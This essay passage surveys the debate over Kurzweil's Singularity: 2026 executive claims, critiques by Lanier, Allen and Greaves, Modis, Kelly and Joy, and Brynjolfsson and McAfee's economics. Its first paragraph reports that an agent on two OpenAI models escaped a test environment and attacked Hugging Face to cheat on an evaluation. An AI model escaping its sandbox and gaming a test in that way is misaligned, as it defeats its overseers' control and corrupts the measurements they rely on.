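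Altman said much the same that month: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson argued that the incident did not prove a singularity, since the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. But Altman describes a gradual singularity that begins while people remain in control and daily life looks normal, so almost any new ability could count as a sign of it.

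In December Altman once again described the singularity as a future event. He said people were "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast that Sanders (2026) covered in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This time he was talking about machines so far ahead of people that nobody can predict what they will do, which is close to Vinge's meaning. He wanted governments to limit how far ahead the machines get, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also thought that GDP might fall as AI made things cheaper, even while people lived much better. If so, the kind of economic statistics that convinced Stripe could fail to show Altman's singularity at all.

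Clark gave the clearest definition, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as the period in which AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He cited AI's work on long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Mathematics already fits his definition. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Clark's case for science as a whole is weaker, because many fields still depend on slow experiments, and he himself called the year's results "the first signs" that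 AI may be capable of science at the frontier.

Hassabis was more careful. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity", and told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". At Stanford he described it as the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He expects AGI in about 2030, within a year or so of Kurzweil's date for human-level machines. They appear to be about fifteen years apart on the singularity mainly because Hassabis uses the word for a step that Kurzweil calls its precursor.

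The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term, which is fair to Altman but not to Hassabis, who by June had explained what he meant. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus then tried several definitions, including the loss of human control, Good's ultraintelligent machine and Kurzweil's merger, and argued that the world had met none of them. He added that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. Musk made his claim as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Stripe sells its services to most of the leading AI companies. These interests are a good reason to ask for definitions and data, but they don't refute the claims, just as Kurzweil's grief doesn't refute his.

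Most of these speakers meant that change has become too fast for people to follow, or that AI has begun to speed up research, including research on AI itself. Kurzweil's account of the years before the Singularity includes both ideas. If the speakers are right, the early part of his forecast looks more plausible, especially the date of 2029. But saying "it has begun" does not by itself confirm his forecast. People were still choosing the research goals and checking the results in August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and none of the speakers announced that human and machine minds had merged, which Kurzweil dates to about 2045.

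### Kurzweil's own position in 2026

Kurzweil has kept to his dates. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on the podcast where Musk had made his declaration: "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He noted that Musk says 2026, and replied that many things will resemble AGI before 2029 without convincing everyone. In September the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he still expected the merger by 2045.

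In November he described the merger more loosely. People have already put language and purpose inside a machine, he said in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), and "that's a way of us expanding who we are". In that sense people have been merging with their tools since they learned to write, and nobody could test his claim by waiting for a particular year. His prediction that people will connect their brains to "virtual neurons" in the cloud is much easier to test. Kurzweil has a professional interest in such connections because he advises Subsense, a company that works on links between brains and computers.

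*Fortune* printed his remarks beside a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider. She argues that too many changes to a brain may leave a different person in its place, so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their own lives. If she is right, the merger could happen in 2045 as predicted and still not give anyone the longer life that drew many people to the idea.

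## Objections from technologists, and Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil's first serious critics were mostly other technologists. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) recalled that they had objected to his 1999 book and 2001 essay on the grounds that Moore's law would end, software was "stuck in the mud", and the brain was too complicated. He wrote *The Singularity Is Near* to answer them. The complaint about software has since been tested, because AI improved enormously by a method that neither Kurzweil nor these critics had favoured. The objections to his charts of history depend less on recent events and hold up better.

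### Lanier on software and people

Jaron Lanier, who pioneered virtual reality, accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but complained that programmers weren't getting much better at using it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. The job took about an hour around 1990, but ten years later it ran overnight on a far faster laptop. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read the disks, and many programs need more than twice as long for a problem twice as large. For example, a program that compares every file with every other needs about four times as long when the number of files doubles.

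Lanier also called software "brittle", because a small error can break a whole program. Large programs accumulate old code that fits badly with the new, and programmers make this worse when they rush to release the next version. People would have to write the software that first let computers design their successors, and "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". Some of his colleagues hoped that Moore's law would let a neural net grow large enough to rewrite its own operating system. He answered that the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much, just as germs soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls.

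Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a field by the difficulties of one's current work. He gave the example of biochemists in 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. Many thought the rest would take centuries. He argued that software had improved too. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of hardware doubled every year.

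Kurzweil concedes much of Lanier's point with those two rates. Over thirty years, hardware would improve about a billionfold and programmers' productivity only 32-fold. His speech-recognition example doesn't close that gap. The number of words per dollar rose 10,000-fold in sixteen years, but at his rate programmers became only about six times as productive, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as faster chips and more customers to share the cost of development.

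Kurzweil had a better answer, which turned out to be the most important point in the exchange. It came from his own field, pattern recognition. Programs that people write rule by rule tend to be brittle, but neural nets and similar methods organise themselves as they learn from examples, so they can become more complex without becoming equally brittle. He did not call these methods an easy short cut.

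Lanier also worried that people who think of themselves as computers will lower themselves to the level of their machines. If a judge in a Turing test can't tell a machine from a person, he wrote, the machine may have become smarter or the person may have become less intelligent. As an example, he said Americans were already borrowing money they didn't need because simple credit-rating programs gave them better ratings for it. Kurzweil replied that no machine had yet passed an unrestricted Turing test. He agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters and that science can't measure it directly. His reply doesn't resolve whether a pass would reflect a smarter machine or a less intelligent person. This matters for his prediction that a machine will pass by 2029, because judges used to talking with machines may demand less of them. Long conversations with hostile, expert judges would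 reduce the problem.

### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the software objection comes from *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They granted that a singularity might happen one day but did not expect it by 2045. They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, that smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that researchers had only begun to gain that understanding.

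Allen and Greaves also expected this understanding to come slowly, because of what they called the "complexity brake". They observed that scientists who look more deeply into a natural system usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Researchers who examined the brain more closely, for example, found more variation among its neurons. Understanding the brain, they wrote, was "getting harder as we learn more". Progress was also irregular, since a major insight could at any time force researchers to rethink ideas they had thought settled.

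Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each advance makes the next one easier, while under the complexity brake each makes the next one harder. Both effects can occur at once, as when a better microscope speeds up research but also reveals new things to explain, and the pace of progress depends on which is larger. Allen and Greaves did not measure either. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain, duplicating one from scans, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts found too little support to judge the claim, because knowing that progress is slow and that much remains to be done isn't enough to estimate a completion date. Kurzweil's trends in brain scanning aren't enough to estimate one either.

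Kurzweil complained that the two men had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. They had written that his "laws" would work until they didn't. Kurzweil answered that this is true of a single method but not of computing as a whole. He compared his law to thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Similarly, he argued, individual technology projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is smooth.

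The comparison with a gas shows that disorderly parts can produce an orderly total, but not that computing works this way. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules that obey unchanging laws, whereas computing has had five basic methods, and a few companies with limited budgets make most of the important decisions.

Kurzweil repeated his argument that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, and explained how so little information could specify 100 trillion connections. He said the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms with much the same design, and the cerebellum repeats its patterns billions of times. Scientists could therefore learn how a type of neuron works and how the modules connect without studying each circuit individually. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain is too big to understand, though even a short design can take a long time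 to decipher.

### How trained networks changed the argument

In the autumn of 2014, the MIT cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio said that computers able to interpret images on their own were at least twenty years away. A month later, Google released a program that did so, according to The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. Allen had offered a test, noting that existing AI could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A reader discussing the test in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* suspected that human-level AI would not be far off by the time a machine could draw that inference, which ordinary language models now do easily.

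They do so without the prior understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary, because training finds a network's settings, so nobody has to know them in advance. The method also avoids Lanier's objection that people couldn't write the software, because they no longer write most of it by hand. His argument about germs and owls has also proved weak, since the same general method, with more data and computing power, has produced programs that translate, write code and solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

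So the critics overestimated how much people had to understand before they could build capable machines. They were closer to the truth about how hard that understanding is to reach, since engineers still can't fully explain how their trained networks arrive at an answer. Lanier complained in 2000 that AI was becoming a craft whose practitioners hoped useful programs would evolve and cared little about how they worked. His description fits the field better now than it did then. It is still unclear whether such a craft can produce Kurzweil's Singularity, but it has achieved much more than Lanier, Allen or Greaves expected.

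The same history counts against the route Kurzweil favoured. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years", or by about 2026. Neuroscientists still lack working models of most of those regions. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil had stressed that "the brain is not one big neural net" and had expected engineers to combine separate models of its parts. The networks behind language models are much more uniform and get most of their abilities from training on text.

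Kurzweil can fairly point out that he had also listed neural nets trained on written documents. In 2006 he described copying the brain as something like an "existence proof" that the software would be available in time. But he used trends in brain research to predict when the software would arrive. If machines reach human level by 2029, he will have been right about the year largely for reasons he had treated as secondary. His success would then be weaker evidence for his 2045 prediction, which depends on still more trends of the same kind.

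### Modis on S-curves and milestones

Kurzweil's charts of accelerating history used turning points, or milestones, that Theodore Modis had collected. Modis thinks that Kurzweil misused them. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objected first to the exponential curve itself. Natural growth, he argued, follows an S-curve called the logistic, whose speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains:

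dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

X is the size of the growing thing, M is its ceiling and a sets the growth rate. When X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. By the time X reaches 13 percent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent higher than X. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, takes this as roughly the point where most people could tell the curves apart.

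Modis then tried to estimate how much growth remains. Kurzweil had written that many trends were near the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because stretching the vertical scale of the graph moves the apparent bend to another year. So he took the knee to mean the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. He placed it between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling for American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. If the same holds for Kurzweil's trends, they have at most about a fourteenfold increase left, far too little for a singularity.

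The estimate depends on where one puts the knee, a choice Modis admits is subjective. Suppose an observer in 1990 had put the knee at that year because chips were already changing society. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors would have passed the fourteenfold ceiling before 1998. Modis's record with S-curves is also mixed. Using data up to 1988, he correctly forecast that AIDS deaths in the United States would level off as a share of all deaths. But he also declared the internet boom over for the time being, and expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about two thirds of the world's people were online in 2022, which implies roughly 60 percent outside those regions.

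Kurzweil replies to all such arguments that a new S-curve begins when an old one levels off. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, accepts that S-curves follow one another but says that periods of slow growth separate them. He adds in the 2012 chapter that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Kurzweil also expects an ultimate ceiling, though only long after 2045. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, and the early part of an S-curve gives little evidence of that. Modis is right that exponential growth must end, but his method can't show that it will end soon.

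Modis's criticism of the milestone charts is much stronger. He had compiled fourteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he supplied them. Both drew heavily on the other twelve, one of which came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Kurzweil added a list that averaged thirteen of the others and, according to Modis, presented the result as evidence from fifteen independent sources.

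Even independent lists could share the bias towards recent events that Sandberg described. Modis raises this possibility at the end of his 2012 chapter, playing devil's advocate against his own work. Suppose that exactly one important event happens every year for 10,000 years, so that history never speeds up, and that an event's chance of making the list falls in proportion to its age.

| Years ago | Events that happened | Share that people list | Events listed | Average gap on the list |
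|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 to 100 | 900 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 100 years |
| 100 to 10 | 90 | 1 in 10 | 9 | 10 years |

The listed events seem to come ten times as fast in each period as in the one before, although the true rate never changed. The gaps between events also shrink towards the year the list was made. A historian who made a list the same way in the year 1000 would have seen history accelerate towards that year.

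Lanier (2000) had raised a related suspicion in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, where he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and some failed Mars probes, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Kurzweil answered that adding more machines to his data made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from about 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001.

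That answer is convincing for computers, because anyone can look up a machine's speed and price, and those figures don't change when older machines are forgotten. It isn't convincing for the lists of milestones, because the compiler decides what counts as an event. Some of the acceleration in human history is surely real, but we can't tell how much from the lists.

The same difficulty affects Modis's own test. When he fitted an exponential to his data, it predicted milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, then ever more of them until change became infinite by about 2023. An S-curve put the next milestone in about 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis judged that none of the exponential's first three milestones had appeared. Change did not become infinite in 2023, so that curve was wrong. But someone who counts the smartphone, gene editing and deep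 learning as milestones could say that the first three arrived roughly on time. Modis suggests that the 2033 milestone may turn out to be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, which is similar to what Kurzweil predicts.

### Kelly and the receding date

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so people at any date can look ahead and see a steep rise. Kelly also cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended the line on Kurzweil's chart of milestones.

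Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was invalid because the chart measured time in years before the present on a logarithmic scale, where a line can never reach the present or a future date. He said the charts showed only that change had accelerated in the past. He is right, so the milestones don't support the 2045 date even if the lists are sound.

He also agreed that exponential growth is smooth, but denied that every doubling matters equally. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million was just as fast, but changed the world because it affected a much larger share of humanity.

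Kurzweil is right on this point, provided he can say in advance which level matters. The world's population is a natural scale for the internet, and human ability is a natural scale for machine intelligence. He uses human ability for his 2029 date, but the 2045 date has no comparable scale, because he chose a billion times humanity's capacity as the threshold. Kelly's objection therefore weakens the case for 2045 much more than the case for 2029.

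Kelly made a broader claim to the historian Nils Gilman, who described their conversation in September in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026). Kelly said that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. Language was one, he said, and no caveman announced that it was about to reorganise society. The AI singularity would likewise always seem "about to happen". The example is a little unfair, because nobody could have announced the arrival of language without having it. People can recognise some large changes while living through them, and a machine that passes a demanding Turing test would be easy to notice. Kelly is more persuasive about the years before a singularity, when any fast improvement can look like the start of the final rise.

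Kelly also complained that people expect AI to make everyone immortal or kill everyone, with "nothing in between". He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to get better gradually and unevenly, with new problems at every step. Kurzweil's stated view is closer to this than his reputation suggests. In his reply to Lanier, he called the coming changes "neither utopian nor dystopian" and expected "profound new problems and dangers". But unlike a protopian, Kurzweil expects a date after which people will live as long as they like.

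### Joy and the case for stopping

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast and was horrified by it. His article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), concerned genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or germ can spread far beyond where it was released. Lanier summarised two of Joy's scenarios. In one, machines learn to reproduce and improve themselves, then push humanity aside. In the other, cheap computing makes biology so easy to manipulate that one madman can create an epidemic aimed at a single race. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

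Kurzweil usually defended Joy's view that the technology was feasible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take a century at the current rate of progress, but said that progress would accelerate and it would take only 25 years. His estimate pointed to about 2026, and nobody has built a nonbiological machine of this kind. Joy's warning about biology has held up better, since researchers have now used AI to design working viruses.

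Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy as too broad. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures and wealth, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He expected the least responsible people to continue the research underground, without oversight, while responsible scientists would be unable to develop defences. He preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, and supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Although he and Joy disagreed about how much research to give up, both thought some knowledge was too dangerous to publish, and in a joint *New York Times* article in 2005 they criticised the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

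Kurzweil has since seemed to doubt that ethical objections slow technology down. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes a January 2020 remark in which he compared such debates to "stones in a stream" and said that they had not held up these technologies for even a week. If that were always true, his own narrow limits would be useless too. The history of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, suggests that limits can work better than his remark implies. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers observed it until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year.

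That pause worked partly because the biologists could name the experiments that worried them. Kurzweil's approach requires the same precision, which is possible for a virus genome or a self-copying machine. It is much harder for a general-purpose AI system, because the knowledge that helps a researcher design a vaccine can also help someone design a virus.

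## Brynjolfsson and McAfee's second machine age

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Andrew McAfee, who studies how companies use technology, assumed that computers would keep improving and asked who would gain from it. They were colleagues at MIT when they wrote *Race Against the Machine* (2011), a short ebook, and *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a bestseller. Both books borrow Kurzweil's idea that steady doubling catches people by surprise, but use it to explain jobs and incomes.

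The ebook *Race Against The Machine* began with a puzzle about the American recession of 2007–09. In a summary under the same title, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) noted that unemployment rose by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009, the largest rise since the war. By 2010 investment in equipment and software was back to 95 percent of its peak, and layoffs had returned to normal. Companies that buy equipment usually hire people as well, but this time they hired very few.

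Most economists thought the economy was growing too slowly to put people back to work. Others blamed a long decline in innovation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought that innovation had sped up so much that many workers couldn't keep up, and they called the result a "Great Restructuring". They saw some human skills becoming more valuable than ever, so unlike the writer Jeremy Rifkin in 1995, they did not predict the end of work.

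The ordinary explanation, a weak economy, probably accounts for most of the missing hiring, since American unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in late 2019, when computers could do far more than in 2011. That recovery doesn't refute Brynjolfsson and McAfee's other claim, that technology was changing how much different people earn. This claim became the centre of their second book.

### Three forces

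*The Second Machine Age* opens with the historian Ian Morris's index of social development, which rises very slowly for thousands of years and then climbs steeply after the improvement of the steam engine in the late eighteenth century. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress this single upturn, which they credit mostly to the steam engine, and they expect computers to produce another. Kurzweil's charts of milestones instead show history accelerating throughout.

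One of their three reasons is exponential improvement in computing. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that computers could not take over driving in traffic, because nobody can write down rules for everything a driver notices. Google's experimental cars were soon driving on public roads. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to software that translated business messages almost instantly. They overstated the progress in 2012 when they wrote that the challenge of automatic driving "has largely been met". Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public only in 2020, and at first only in part of the Phoenix area.

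Another is digitisation, the conversion of text, sound, maps and much else into data that computers can copy. Many people can use the same information without using it up, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. The 2014 book gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that collects the speed and position of its users' phones. Each driver gets a better route because the others send data too.

The last is recombination. Most inventions combine existing ones, as Waze combined phones, satellite positioning and digital maps. Each new digital product therefore becomes a component that later entrepreneurs can use. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas, since ten ideas can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that even if technology stopped advancing, people could never exhaust the possible combinations.

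But most combinations of ideas are worthless, and someone has to find the good ones. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose theory of recombinant growth the 2014 book uses, concluded that the limit on growth may be people's capacity to turn ideas into something usable. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's answer is to have more people search. They count the billions of people who have recently gained phones and internet access among the main reasons for optimism, because any of them might now contribute to science or start a business.

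All three forces had been at work for decades, so they don't explain why machines improved so suddenly around 2010. A review at InfoQ fairly criticised the book for leaving out a plausible and more specific cause, the progress of neural nets and deep learning. Large neural nets needed cheaper chips and digitised data, but no one could have predicted from those alone which abilities would appear, or when.

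### The second half of the chessboard

To explain the suddenness, Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrowed the chessboard story from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which an emperor owes the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square and twice as many for each square after it. The first 32 squares hold 2³² − 1 grains, or about 4.3 billion, roughly the yield of one large field. The whole board holds a pile bigger than Mount Everest. Kurzweil remarked that the emperor could still be an emperor after the first half of the board, and that the trouble began in the second.

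The two authors then asked when computing had entered its own second half. McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, a set of lecture slides, shows the whole calculation on one line:

1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006

Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrow Kurzweil's image of a chessboard on which a quantity doubles with each square. They start in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to track business investment in information technology, and assume a doubling every 1.5 years, a common version of Moore's law. The 32 doublings from the first square to the thirty-third, where the second half of the board begins, end in 2006. That is shortly before the driverless cars and Watson, which they took as early examples of what the second half would bring.

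Kurzweil had already declared the first half of the chessboard finished in his 1999 book, where he counted about 32 doublings since the first working computers of the 1940s. *The age of spiritual machines* (Mukerjee, 2010) reproduces the passage. By 2001 Kurzweil put the number at "slightly more than 32". In *Turing’s Prophecy*, he places the first square in the Second World War, with the Z3, a programmable computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed in 1941.

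The two counts differ mainly because they start in different years. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers reaches its thirty-second doubling after 1941 in about 1996. If the count starts in 1958, the same curve reaches that doubling in 2005, within a year of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's date, although the curve measures computation per dollar and Moore's law counts transistors.

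The doubling time matters even more. Gordon Moore observed a doubling every 12 months in 1965 and every 24 months in the mid-1970s, and the popular figure is 18 months. The table gives the year of the 32nd doubling at each rate and adds Intel's first microprocessor as a third possible starting point.

| Start | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, Zuse's Z3 | 1973 | 1989 | 2005 |
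| 1958, IT investment statistics | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1971, first Intel microprocessor | 2003 | 2019 | 2035 |

Someone who preferred a doubling time of 24 months could start in 1958, arrive at 2022, and treat the release of ChatGPT that November as confirmation. In the 2014 book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the calculation a bit of fun and admit that a different start or doubling time would move the break.

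The board has no threshold in the middle either, because every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. When the emperor runs out depends on how much rice he owns. If he owned a thousand large fields instead of one, he could fill about ten more squares. Similarly, a computer can do a task once it has enough power for that task, and speech recognition needs less than driving. The story explains well why people underestimate doubling, but it can't be used to predict when a computer will be able to do a task unless somebody first works out how much computing the task requires.

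### Bounty and spread

*The Second Machine Age* uses "bounty" to mean the gains from digital technology, including more output, greater variety and lower prices. GDP misses part of the bounty because it counts goods at the price people pay. A $1,000 encyclopedia adds $1,000 to GDP when someone buys it, but a free online one adds almost nothing, even if the reader prefers it.

"Spread" is the growing gap between those who do well and everyone else. *Technology Shall Lead Us*, the economist Arnold Kling's review of the book in Law & Liberty, quotes the book's simplest explanation. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for one dollar, the worker must accept a dollar an hour or find another way to earn a living. But someone who uses digital technology to sell a talent to a million new customers might earn a million times as much as before. Brynjolfsson and McAfee contrast Kodak, which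 once employed nearly 150,000 people, with Instagram, a photo-sharing service that 15 people created.

The book distinguishes three groups of winners: workers whose skills computers make more valuable, "superstars" who can serve a whole market, and owners of capital. Gains to any of these groups can raise average income without raising the median, the income of the person in the middle. Suppose five people earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and new software raises the highest income to $170,000. Average income rises from $50,000 to $70,000, but the median stays at $50,000. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could therefore accept the evidence that American median income had stagnated and still deny that innovation had slowed. Brynjolfsson told WBUR (2012) that the economic pie was growing but a shrinking part of the population was getting the gains.

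How badly the median worker has done depends on which purchases are counted. Law & Liberty credits Brynjolfsson and McAfee with presenting both sides. The median worker's pay buys much more food and many more household goods than it did a few decades ago, but it has stagnated if the comparison includes health insurance and university fees. Computers had done little to make these two services cheaper, so both the bounty and incomes were uneven.

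It is harder to show that technology caused the spread. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report a chief executive who had known for over a decade that computers made many routine office jobs unnecessary, but found it hard to cut them while profits were rising. The recession gave him the opportunity, and he didn't rehire those workers when demand returned. His account illustrates how a slow technical change can look like a sudden result of a recession, though one case doesn't show how common this was.

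McAfee also used a graph of the postwar United States on which corporate investment in software and corporate profits rise in recent decades while the labour share falls. He had removed the scales, so each line shows only how far a quantity is from its own average. This makes the timing of the changes easy to compare but hides their relative sizes. Almost any two quantities that trend over the same decades will also seem related, and trade with China grew in those years too.

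Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt argued in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013) that shifts between occupations, the usual evidence for the effect of computers, did not match the changes in wages. They thought economists should look harder at policy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could partly answer this, since they never claimed that technology acts alone and blamed skills and institutions that had failed to keep up. This makes their position more believable but also hard to test, because it can fit both a country where wages stagnate and one where they rise.

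### Why firms and institutions decide the outcome

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the results of computing depend on people's choices, whereas in Kurzweil's account cheaper computing speeds up progress almost by itself. They treat computing as a general-purpose technology, economists' term for an invention like steam power or electricity that keeps improving and finds uses in nearly every industry. Such a technology brings its full benefits only after companies have invented new ways of working to go with it.

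Electric power is the book's best example. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand near it. When owners switched to electricity, most replaced the engine with a single large motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. Productivity jumped only about thirty years later, when a new generation of managers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Brynjolfsson later built this delay into a model he called the productivity J-curve.

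The delay matters for the argument with Kurzweil because a faster motor would not have shortened it by much. Managers had to think of the new layout, rebuild the factory and train people to work in it. If computing is similar, its price can halve every year while its effect on the economy takes decades. A machine that could plan the reorganisation itself might break this pattern, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee hardly consider one in the two books. In 2012 they still described computers as "lousy general problem solvers".

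Because of this weakness, Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised workers to race with machines instead of against them, citing freestyle chess, in which people and computers may play as a team. In a 2005 tournament, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at managing the machines. They concluded that people were strongest exactly where computers were weak, "creating a potentially beautiful partnership".

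Chess also shows how such a partnership can end, because later programs became so strong that a human partner had little left to add. The advice is sound as long as people do some part of the job better, but it gives no reason to expect that they always will. Brynjolfsson and McAfee partly allowed for this by writing that people still win "at least for now".

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also wanted governments to act. The United States had fallen from first to tenth in the share of its citizens with a college degree, and they recommended better schools, in which teachers would measure what works and copy it. In their 2014 book, they added more spending on basic research and infrastructure, easier immigration for skilled workers, prizes for solving well-defined problems, and weaker software patents, which they thought protected inventors too much. If work became scarce, they preferred a negative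 income tax, under which the government tops up low earnings, to an unconditional basic income, because they thought people need work for reasons besides money and a top-up on earnings keeps a reason to work.

Most of the policies Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend would have been good even without computers, which is a strength for a government unsure what technology will do. But *The Second Machine Age* describes a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and the policies look small in comparison. Better schools take about twenty years to produce better workers, and by Brynjolfsson and McAfee's estimate, computers would have doubled in power thirteen times by then.

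### What the 2014 book says about the Singularity

Brynjolfsson and McAfee discuss the Singularity in the last chapter of *The Second Machine Age*, "Technology and the Future", after more familiar dangers such as accidents in closely connected computer systems. They describe two stories about conscious machines. In the dark one, familiar from the *Terminator* films, machines turn on humanity. In the hopeful one, people upload their minds and join the machines in a technological singularity. Brynjolfsson and McAfee trace the term to Vinge, report Kurzweil's date of 2045, and credit Kurzweil with doing more than anyone else to explain exponential improvement.

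Asked how plausible either story is, Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer, "We honestly don't know." They advise never saying never about digital technology but think there is still a long way to go. They argue that Watson and the driverless car mislead people because a machine can do something human without doing it in a human way. Watson could win *Jeopardy!* without knowing that it had won, just as planes fly without flapping their wings.

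Brynjolfsson and McAfee were agnostic about the Singularity but gave a reason for doubting that it was close. That reason is weaker than it looks. Whether Watson understood anything matters for Kurzweil's merger of human and machine minds, but it has little bearing on jobs or economic growth, because a machine can do human work without thinking as people do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee knew this, since their economic argument depends on such machines. They needed evidence about how general the machines could become, and there wasn't much in 2014.

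Brynjolfsson and McAfee agree with Kurzweil about the trend and that it takes people by surprise. Brynjolfsson told WBUR that "even technologists are caught off guard". The pair also expected large changes fairly soon, and in an MIT profile they placed the "fundamentally different kind of world" within their children's lives rather than a century away. But they set no year for human-level machines and did not forecast a merger of humans and machines. They end the chapter by stating that technology is not destiny, whereas Kurzweil thinks that almost nothing people decide can slow the trend for long.

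### Kling's comparison with Kurzweil

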